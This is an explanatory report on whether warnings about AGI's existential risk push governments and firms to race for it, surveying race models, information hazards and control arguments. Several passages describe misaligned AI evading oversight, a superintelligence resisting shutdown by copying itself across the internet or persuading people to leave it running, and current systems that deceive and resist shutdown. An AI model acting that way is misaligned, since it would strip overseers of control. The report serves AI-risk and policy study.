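# How existential-risk warnings can signal that AGI is worth racing for

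## What a warning about AGI tells its listener

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and fieldmice. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

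Some of the people working to build AGI also warn about it. They most fear disempowerment, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, with or without extinction. But anyone who warns that AGI might overpower humanity also implies that it would be powerful. A listener may focus on that power, disregard the danger, and decide that their own country or company should build AGI first. In this report, "the prize" means the power or wealth that such a listener hopes to gain by building and controlling AGI before anyone else.

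The usual route to disempowerment in these warnings is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must have capabilities that could defeat human control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use them that way. People must also have deployed the systems with enough access and permissions to do harm.

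Newcomers find the propensity strange. It need not involve malice or anyone's instructions. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched its designers' goal only while the coin stayed put. Such a mismatch is called misalignment, and in a game it is harmless. The worry is about a misaligned system that can also resist correction. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will detect the problem in time.

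### Four claims in one sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, probably the best-known warning of this kind. In a single sentence, its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts shared them.

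Anyone who signs that sentence makes or implies several claims. One is that AGI can be built, since nobody would make it a global priority to avert harm from a machine that no one can build. The signatures support this claim more than the wording does, because the people best placed to know whether AGI is possible are among those who signed. Another claim is that AGI would be powerful, which the word "extinction" is enough to convey.

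The claim that AGI may not be controllable is harder to find, because the sentence doesn't specify how extinction would happen. A reader could take it as a warning about loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of everyone, including their builders, or about misuse, in which people use AI systems to kill on a vast scale.

The remaining claim is that the catastrophe would be shared by every party, whoever caused it. "Global priority" suggests this, but the comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war suggest different things. A natural pandemic crosses every border and is no government's asset. Nuclear weapons generally do what their owners want, and several governments keep them because they value what the weapons do for them. A defence official who reads "nuclear war" beside "AI" may well think of an arsenal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*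 (2023) does more to convey a shared hazard, because in it the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for global action and pointed to past cooperation against nuclear war, but people who read only the one-sentence statement don't see this context.

Listeners respond to a warning about AGI according to which of its claims they accept. Those who don't believe AGI is feasible ignore the warning. Those who accept every claim have a reason to want all parties to slow down, though they may doubt that all parties will. The difficult case is the listener who accepts that AGI is feasible and powerful but discounts the rest, because the signatories have then given that listener an expert assessment of how valuable AGI would be.

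Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicted this in a reply to the statement in the magazine Undark. Calo himself thought the risk of extinction was low, and in 2023 he saw no obvious path from the machine-learning models of the day to a system that could form a hostile intent. But he expected the warning to attract others to AI. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote, because businesses would fear being left behind and American policymakers might reason that they had better not let China get there first. These listeners were hypothetical; he named no one who had reasoned this way because of the statement. He also granted that most of the signatories were sincere, but a sincere warning can make AGI seem worth racing for just as well as a cynical one.

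Some public figures voice the power claim alone. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", from a *New York Times* report of September 2026. The slogan leaves out the possibility that everybody loses the race. Yet it is weak evidence about warnings, since a president can learn that AI is powerful from the stock market. Rendall and colleagues take the risk of losing control seriously and conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race. They have to mention the prize to argue against pursuing it, and they observe that the mere possibility of taking over the world by reaching superintelligence first could set off an arms race.

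*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives better evidence that people can hold some of these beliefs about AGI without the others. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 37% that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. The answers clustered into two outlooks, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", and respondents who leaned towards the tool view wanted AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement with the off-switch statement, and those who would never build it averaged 1.8.

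Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, so the respondents who wanted it soon wanted something very powerful that they expected to be able to switch off. Anyone who warns about AGI has to worry about this combination of beliefs. But the sample is small, and only about one person in ten replied. Some of the unworried respondents probably doubted AGI's feasibility rather than its danger, since 42% of the whole sample thought it too far away to be worth worrying about. The correlation also doesn't show which belief came first, and people who want AGI for other reasons may persuade themselves that it could be switched off.

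### Why attention matters when the facts are public

An obvious reply is that the power of AGI is already well known, so one more warning seems unlikely to do harm. Bengio and colleagues trace the fear of losing control of machines back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of these hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to set others to work on it. An attention hazard exists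 when "the mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea or piece of data increases risk, even if it is already known.

Bostrom argues that someone who means harm has countless ways of doing it and must find out which would work best. A society that concentrates its worry on one of them does part of that search for him. If defenders talk constantly about viral attacks, they signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The more accurately they identify their own greatest weakness, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. The standard historical example is an al-Qaeda memo on biological weapons. The effect continues after publication, because each further discussion makes the idea more salient, and people take the amount of "buzz" around an idea as a sign of its merit.

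AGI fits this account fairly well. A one-sentence warning can change how a listener ranks AGI against other technologies, even though it contains no recipe and no new idea. Like Bostrom's adversary, a minister or an investor has to search among many options. Dozens of technologies compete for money, and the signatures of the people who run the leading laboratories are a strong hint about which one matters most. One difference is that Bostrom's adversary wants to do harm, whereas a minister who races for AGI usually hopes to protect the country, and harm follows only if control fails or a rival reacts badly. The definition still covers the minister, because it requires only that attention raise the risk. It also assumes that the information is true. If AGI would give its builder no usable power, a listener who races for it has made a mistake, and the remedy would be a better explanation.

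Silence also carries risks. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He concedes that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, but adds that "one likes to believe" they reduce risk on balance. He expresses this as a hope, and his paper catalogues the ways information can do harm without measuring how often it does.

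### The friend who heard half

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagines someone trying to persuade a friend to care about the risks of AI. The person plans to argue that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it too fast could be dangerous. They have to start with AI's power, because the friend will not care about danger from a weak technology. The power is also easier to understand, so the friend grasps it before the danger, announces that the people or countries they like must be the first to build AI, and "runs off to help build powerful AI as fast as possible".

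The story works because the claims depend on one another in one direction only. AI must be powerful before it can threaten humanity, so whoever hears that it is dangerous will infer that it is powerful. Nothing takes the listener from power to danger except an account of how control might fail, and that account is long and odd. Field's survey offers some support here. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people can always turn the AI off. Among the less familiar, 41% thought so. (People who already worry are more likely to read up on the subject, so the difference may owe as much to prior concern as to understanding.)

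Karnofsky, a well-placed observer, says he has seen something like this happen in "multiple significant instances", but he declines to give examples, so readers can't check the claim. He worries most about people in and around governments, especially in national security, who he thinks are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers to the whole world. He still thinks raising awareness has done more good than harm. Without it, he argues, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been working on the risks.

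The friend in the story has chosen what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, where the concern is whether the right or the wrong people will build powerful AI first. In the caution frame, the concern is whether haste could make everyone lose. Karnofsky had described both in an earlier essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*. People who adopt the caution frame favour trust between the major powers, less money for AI research, and time to work out how to build systems that do what people intend. Those who adopt the competition frame want to speed up the countries or laboratories they trust. Steps that look important in one frame often look harmful in the other.

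Karnofsky expects the competition frame to win by default, mostly for reasons of motivation. He thinks people are more excited to help the good side beat the bad side than to avoid an impersonal disaster that sloppy design or a general rush might cause, and that they are overconfident about which side is good. Competing is also lucrative and energising, unlike holding back, and people find it easier to dread falling behind a frightening rival than to dread misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction. These reasons are plausible but don't rest on data. Karnofsky also puts "serious weight on both frames", so he does not regard everyone who wants to compete as confused.

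Karnofsky notes that a person can start from the caution frame, having heard the whole warning, and still want haste, in the hope that one country will gain a lead long enough to let it slow down later and take care. The listener's response then depends heavily on how likely they think it is that whoever builds AGI can control it. Opinions on that vary widely. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%.

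The friend's conclusion might be a misunderstanding or a defensible bet, and three questions have to be kept apart. The first is whether the inference holds, that is, whether the builder of an AGI that could disempower humanity stands to gain anything by getting there first. The second is whether real audiences draw that inference, and whether anyone can trace their decision to a warning rather than to the technology's visible success. The third is whether wording changes what they conclude. Field's survey gives an early hint that wording may make little difference. Respondents read one of four short texts, which ranged from an explanation of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to an ordinary news story that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, and their views barely changed whichever text they read. But Field measured how worried people were, not whether a text made them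 keener to race.

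## Does the power to disempower humanity imply power for whoever controls it?

Karnofsky's imaginary friend gets from "AI could become enormously powerful" to "our side must build it first" in one step. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- AGI could overpower humanity.
- Someone could direct that ability.
- The builder would be the one directing it.
- The builder's lead would last long enough to matter.

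An AGI's builder gains nothing unless all of these conditions hold. An asteroid could destroy any army on Earth, but a general would have no use for one that nobody can steer.

A warning about loss of control supports the claim that AGI would be powerful, often in detail. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest that misaligned AGIs could design weapons more powerful than any under human control and gain access to the facilities to make them. They consider deploying power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk "even if we can't identify specific paths" to power, so their case doesn't depend on the weapons. They presumably include such examples because readers ask how a takeover would happen, but a defence ministry could read the same passage as a list of capabilities to acquire. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes an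 AI system that could run as millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Such a system would be a frightening opponent, but its speed and scale would also make it very attractive as a workforce.

According to the same warning, nobody could direct the AGI, not even its builder. The warning's effect on the claim about the lead is less obvious. Many people who worry about AGI expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research, producing better AI systems faster and faster. Whoever started first might then gain a very large lead, which encourages racing, but would also have very little time to work out how to control the result.

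### A one-actor example

A hypothetical example shows how a warning can push a listener toward or away from building AGI. Suppose a government with no rivals is deciding whether to build it. Let *q* be the government's estimate of the probability that whoever builds AGI can control it. Let *V* be the gain if control succeeds and *L* the loss if it fails. Abstaining is worth zero and building is worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*L*, so the government should build when *qV* exceeds (1 − *q*)*L*.

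| Illustrative case | *q* | *V* | *L* | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| After it, with control still thought likely | 0.7 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| After it, with control thought unlikely | 0.4 | 100 | 100 | −20 |
| After it, with extinction given ten times the weight | 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | −10 |

At first the government thinks AGI is useful and a little risky. The warning convinces it that AGI is far more powerful, which makes both the prize and the loss ten times larger. It also convinces the government that control is less certain. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the government thinks disaster is three times as likely, but building becomes five times as attractive. The warning makes building less attractive than it was only if *q* falls below 0.54, and the government should abstain only if *q* falls below 0.5.

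The last row shows how much the decision depends on *L*. A government that is 90% sure of control will still abstain if it counts extinction as ten times as bad as the prize is good, but not if it treats extinction as just another way of losing.

If *q* is zero, nobody who understands the situation builds AGI. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) formally proves something close to this. It starts from the "paperclip apocalypse", a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In the model, the paperclip AI could do this only by switching on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. But the second AI would use everything it gained to accumulate more power and return nothing, so the paperclip AI, foreseeing this, leaves it off. The result holds however powerful the first agent is, so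 it would presumably apply to a government too. But it depends on the agent foreseeing the control problem, and people disagree about whether there is one.

### The Manhattan Trap

Real governments do have rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. They accept, for the sake of argument, the beliefs that make such a race attractive, and argue that these beliefs also imply it would be extremely dangerous.

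Racers assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Bostrom uses the broader term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The leap must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because the leading state could not dominate rivals that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Racers also assume that states act rationally, care above all about their survival, and understand what superintelligence could do, since a state that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

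But a rival that shared these beliefs would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this danger and find none reassuring. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, but rivals could monitor its energy use, construction and supply chains, and spies obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, which implies a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

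Even if the United States avoids a war, it still has to control the AI it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to lose control, but argue that the risk is greater if the racers are right that AGI would give them a decisive advantage. First, a system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm its builder if it escaped control. Second, a decisive advantage means surpassing rival AI systems as well as rival armies, which suggests that the winning system would have improved very fast. Control methods that worked on its predecessors might fail on it, and researchers would have little time to devise new ones, especially if the race had drawn people and money away from control research.

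Success would create a different problem, because an advantage over every other state is also an advantage over everyone else at home. That advantage would belong to whoever ran the system, which might be one company, a project leader or a part of the national security establishment. A coup would become far more likely to succeed. Racing would mean asking a few people to build the most powerful weapon in history quickly, in secret and without consulting the public, even though its advocates usually say they want to defend democracy against authoritarian China.

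The point about severity is the hardest to dispute, because it follows from what a decisive advantage is. The point about likelihood is weaker, because Katzke and Futerman's reasoning shows only that losing control is more probable than it would be if progress were slow, though their summary says the racers' assumption implies a "high" probability. Someone who had estimated that probability at one in a thousand could accept every step of the reasoning and still build AGI. Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed states would all prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to.

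### A machine that absorbs power

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further and argues that the winner would have nothing to enjoy. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that humanity is on track to build superintelligence that nobody can control. He says human control is meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

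Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not meet these conditions. First, control is a contest, and their opponent would be faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Second, even a perfectly aligned system would operate too quickly for people to direct. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of their company. A week for the executive is about a year for the company, so a report is long out of date by the time they have read it and replied. Third, companies develop AI under competitive and commercial pressure, which pushes people to hand over decisions and neglect control.

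Fifty times human speed is well within Amodei's range. That speed makes AGI look like a vast workforce to one reader and unmanageable to another.

Aguirre concludes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will stop giving people power, as a tool does, and will "more and more absorb power". On this view, the first country or company to build superintelligence would only be the one that introduced an uncontrollable force into the world. In the one-actor example, this means that *q* is close to zero, so the size of *V* no longer matters. If listeners believed this, even the most vivid descriptions of AGI's power wouldn't tempt them to race.

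Not every listener will be persuaded, and the argument has gaps that a racer could use. A ruler might not need to control a superintelligence that already wanted what the ruler wanted. Aguirre holds that control would then be impossible or meaningless, and he may be right, but a ruler who had beaten every rival might not mind lacking control. He also allows that people could, in theory, build a controllable superintelligence from formally verified systems, whose behaviour engineers have proved mathematically, by expanding its capabilities slowly and with extreme care. He thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current practice, but an optimistic engineer could treat it as a research programme. He also cites current systems that deceive people and resist shutdown, but these cases show only that control can fail, not that it must.

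Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety" (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*). So at least one person who helps run a leading laboratory knows the argument, and he seems to have taken it seriously without deciding that his company should stop.

### Whether racing pays

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concede far more to the case for racing than Aguirre does. They grant that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that other countries are racing or probably will. They still argue that racing is against a country's own interests.

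In one list of five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe, only one is a takeover by misaligned AI. A small group could also use an obedient AGI to seize power. A country that feared falling behind could start a preventive war. Repeated shocks from rapid change could wear down institutions until they collapsed. Or competition could lead people to hand decisions to AI little by little, until they no longer ran anything. Solving alignment would address only the takeover. Someone who has heard only about misalignment will therefore tend to think that a technical fix makes AGI's power safe to acquire.

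Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, which is little help to a developer who can't stop without falling behind. Researchers would also have less time. If a race doubles the pace of development, they get half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

Later in the paper, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum drop the assumption that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. A country one step ahead of its rivals may not be able to dominate them, and might have to be fifteen steps ahead. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the leading model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 means that a company can withstand the most determined efforts of a powerful state. Rivals could also sabotage the project or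 bomb its data centres. An intelligence explosion might create a big enough gap, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the outcome, in which case no country would have the advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the argument with payoffs for two countries. On the racer's view, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0, so each country does better by racing whatever the other one does. To account for the dangers, they lower the mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. They then lower racing alone from 4 to 3, because the decisive advantage may never materialise. A country whose rival holds back now has no reason to race, but it has no reason to hold back either, since both options are worth 3.

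They intend the numbers to show only an order of preference. One could also object that the dangers should lower the value of being the only one to race, since a lone racer can lose control too. But in their setup, doubt about the prize removes the incentive to race, and a warning that dwells on how powerful AGI will be tends to remove that doubt. They think no opponent is certain to race, so they decline to say what a country should do if it faced one.

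### Misalignment as a reason to hurry

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would expose the United States to three dangers: losing, provoking a war, and everyone losing control of AI. They point out that some people have used the last danger as a reason to speed up, though it seems an obvious reason to slow down. Their main example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in June 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely, in part because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Karnofsky described the same hope of getting far enough ahead to slow down later, using some of the lead to work on alignment. Having won, the United States could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

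In the terms of the one-actor example, Aschenbrenner thinks *q* depends on the size of the lead, so a country improves its chance of control by getting further ahead. Someone who reasons this way may respond to worse news about misalignment by racing harder, because the lead has become more valuable.

Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan was supposed to work. It assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war, and could then either intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. An American monopoly might also empower a dictator at home. Aschenbrenner assumed that the US government would consider safety important, but the Trump administration has declared that it wants "global AI dominance" and, in their view, has shown little concern about alignment.

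That last objection is the strongest. A lead makes nobody safer until its holder gives some of it up, and a government that has spent years and a fortune getting ahead will find that hard. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead big enough to let its holder slow down for safety is also big enough to frighten a rival into attacking. Neither point refutes the underlying reasoning that if a careless country were certain to build superintelligence, a careful one would have a reason to build it first.

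### How much control a racer needs

Aguirre's five conditions are demanding, and a racer might settle for less. A government that could shut a system down but couldn't understand it would still have something useful. But partial control is useful only while it works. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, observes that people who have control in name but can't exercise it in practice have lost it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that partial control would work for long against a superintelligence. Being switched off would frustrate almost any goal, so the system would have a strong incentive to prevent it, whether by copying itself across the internet or by persuading people to leave it running.

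Control also has to hold more than once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a later, more powerful AGI might turn out badly even if the first turns out well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that control holds with probability 0.9 for each new generation of systems, independently of the others. The chance that it holds through five generations is 0.59, and through seven it is less than half. A listener who is 90% confident in the first AGI may overlook the added risk from later ones.

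Racers have a better reply: they may not need superintelligence. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AGI as combining high capability, generality and autonomy, and notes that current systems fall short on at least one of these. A country could try to build AI capable enough to dominate its rivals but stop before the AI could dominate the country. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* offers some support for this. It suggests that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If takeover were difficult, an AI would face a more complicated choice, because it might try and fail, and people might be able to keep it under control. Even *Control Inversion* describes a gradual change, which implies a period when AI still gives power to its owners.

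An AGI that people can manage may not give a country a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think that a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, and that other countries will probably be able to keep up if AI develops gradually. If so, slow progress would be easier to control but give the racing country no lasting lead, while progress fast enough to secure one would produce a system that nobody can manage.

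But an AI too weak to disempower humanity may still be strong enough to help a state defeat a rival. The state already has an army, factories and territory, so defeating a rival would require much less of its AI than defeating humanity unaided would. None of the arguments above rules this out. The warning, however, is about a system that could disempower humanity, so a listener who wants to build a weaker one must have some other reason to think it valuable.

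Other listeners accept that control is difficult but trust their own side's engineers more. A general warning about AGI can't prove them wrong, because some engineers are more careful than others. Still, if two countries each believe that their engineers are the better ones, at least one of them is wrong, and a careless rival could steal a careful country's model. Even good engineering would leave some of the danger. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental problem is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the system goes rogue. He thinks that many people have dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. His version of the warning would reach those people, but it would still present superintelligence as a source of power worth racing for.

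Confidence in one's own engineers matters most when a rival may also build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that is about to develop superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control the system. The government believes there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than a loss of control. It therefore builds, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. It would build even if it expected to gain nothing from superintelligence, and it would hold back if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

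## What race models say a warning changes

Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that treats the 20% chance of a Chinese project as fixed, although China's decision may depend on what the United States does. A game-theoretic race model analyses the two decisions together. The modeller states who is racing, what each racer can choose, what each knows about the others, and what each gets from every combination of choices. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no racer would gain by changing only its own choice. Racers in an equilibrium may all be worse off than if they had all held back.

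In such a model, a warning can change racers' behavior only by changing what they believe about the model's inputs. It may make the prize look bigger or the shared hazard look worse. It may also change how much a racer thinks its own speed adds to the hazard. Most warnings give little information about how much speed adds, although the results of several models depend on it.

### A rival who builds anyway

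*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that students who have just understood the argument about superintelligence often ask why anyone is still building it. The usual answer is that if we don't build it, a rival will.

Suppose that is true, and a country faces a rival who will build AGI regardless. The numbers here are invented. If the country holds back, the rival wins and has a 0.7 chance of keeping control of its AGI. A rival's victory with control is worth −50 to the country, and losing control is a catastrophe worth −*L*, so holding back is worth −35 − 0.3*L*. If the country races, it has a half chance of winning a prize worth 100, but haste cuts the winner's chance of keeping control to 0.5. If the winner does keep control, racing is worth 25 on average (half of 100 minus half of 50). Racing is therefore worth 12.5 − 0.5*L* overall,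 which makes it the better choice whenever *L* is below 237.5.

| Illustrative case | Chance of control if the country holds back | Chance of control if it races | Racing pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.5 | *L* is below 237.5 |
| Prize and cost of a rival's victory both ten times larger | 0.7 | 0.5 | *L* is below 2,375 |
| Control harder whoever builds | 0.4 | 0.2 | *L* is below 125 |
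| Haste more damaging | 0.7 | 0.4 | *L* is below 150 |
| Haste harmless | 0.7 | 0.7 | always |

A country that put *L* at 200 would race. If a warning convinced it that AGI was ten times as powerful, making both the prize and the catastrophe ten times as large, *L* would rise to 2,000 and the threshold to 2,375, so the country would still race. As in the one-actor example, the warning deters only if it raises the country's estimate of the catastrophe proportionally more than its estimate of the prize, or lowers its estimate of the chance of control.

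The last row is different because racing leaves the chance of control at 0.7. Racing is then worth 17.5 − 0.3*L* and holding back is worth −35 − 0.3*L*, so racing is better by 52.5 whatever *L* is. Even if the country believes there is a 30% chance of extinction, that risk gives it no reason to hold back, however much worse than losing it considers extinction, because it faces the same risk either way. So it matters a good deal whether a warning persuades listeners that their own haste makes the outcome worse.

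### Teams that choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

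A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a payoff of 0 for everyone means the disaster hits all firms equally. This shared risk still gives each team a reason to be careful, because cutting safety makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

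The model has no separate parameter for the size of the disaster, so a warning has to work through enmity, which measures how bad losing is compared with catastrophe. With the payoffs of the two-party example, enmity is 150/(100 + *L*), which is 1 when *L* is 50 and 0.5 when *L* is 200. A listener who learns that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought should mind losing relatively less and take more care. But if the warning makes winning, losing and catastrophe all seem more consequential by the same factor, enmity doesn't change.

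Danger rises with enmity, and usually with the number of teams. It falls when capability counts for more than risk-taking. Surprisingly, giving teams more information can also raise the danger. With two teams, enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, capability can count for twice as much as safety. In that case, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. With enmity of 0.5, the last two figures fall to 19% and 23%.

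A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has no particular reason to gamble. Once it learns that it is weak, it cuts safety to make up the difference. When everyone can see that two teams are close, the leader cuts safety as well, by just enough to make it pointless for the second team to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, in Bostrom's sense. (There is an exception: when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.)

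A laboratory executive who warns that AGI is dangerous and perhaps two years away also gives rivals information about the state of the race. In this model, that information could raise the danger even if nobody changed their mind about how powerful or deadly AGI would be. However, the model's teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn to take risks but have no chance to reassure one another.

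### When the shared risk cancels out

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches the bleakest conclusion about warnings. He models a preemption game, a race in which each side fears that the other will act first. Two states each decide when to deploy an AGI of value *V* at a cost of *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster of size *D*. In the simplest case, the winner takes everything. The payoffs are then:

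- The state that deploys gets π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- The state that waits gets −(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Each state therefore prefers to deploy first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is 10 and π is 0.5. The states then race once AGI is worth more than 20. If *D* is 1,000, deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth at least 1,020. Tan calls the range between 20 and 1,020 the suicide region, because each state deploys there even though it expects to lose. Raising *D* to 10,000 widens the region, but the states still race once AGI is worth more than 20.

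Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives, so the cost of war counts in favour of waiting. He expects a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, to raise estimates of *D* and change little else. But bad news could still deter states by lowering π, which doesn't cancel out of his formula. If the warning shot also cut their estimate of π from 0.5 to 0.1, they would not race until AGI was worth 100. They would hold back because an AGI that probably won't obey is worth less to its owner, and the size of the catastrophe would still not affect their decision.

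The incentive to go first is stronger if each state thinks it is the more careful one. The disaster term then no longer cancels, and the advantage of going first grows by *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If a state puts its own chance at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, a *D* of 1,000 adds 100 to the value of going first, which is ten times the cost of building. That state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. With these beliefs, a more frightening warning speeds up the race, because the people who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry. The American government that Katzke and Futerman describe reasoned in much the same way.

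### When a pause changes what the rival does

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also assume that a disaster would strike everyone, but they find that a high enough risk stops the race. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. The further that firm goes above it, the higher the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

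Two firms level at the threshold could race ahead of it or pace themselves along it. Pacing is worth more to both once the hazard from racing exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. If, for example, profits would grow by 4% a year under racing and 2% under pacing, the break-even hazard is equivalent to about 2% a year. A warning that raises expectations of both profit and hazard may not change which option is worth more.

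A firm can prefer that both pace themselves and still race because it expects its rival to. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint from a level start is not.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what each firm expects of the other decides between them.
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

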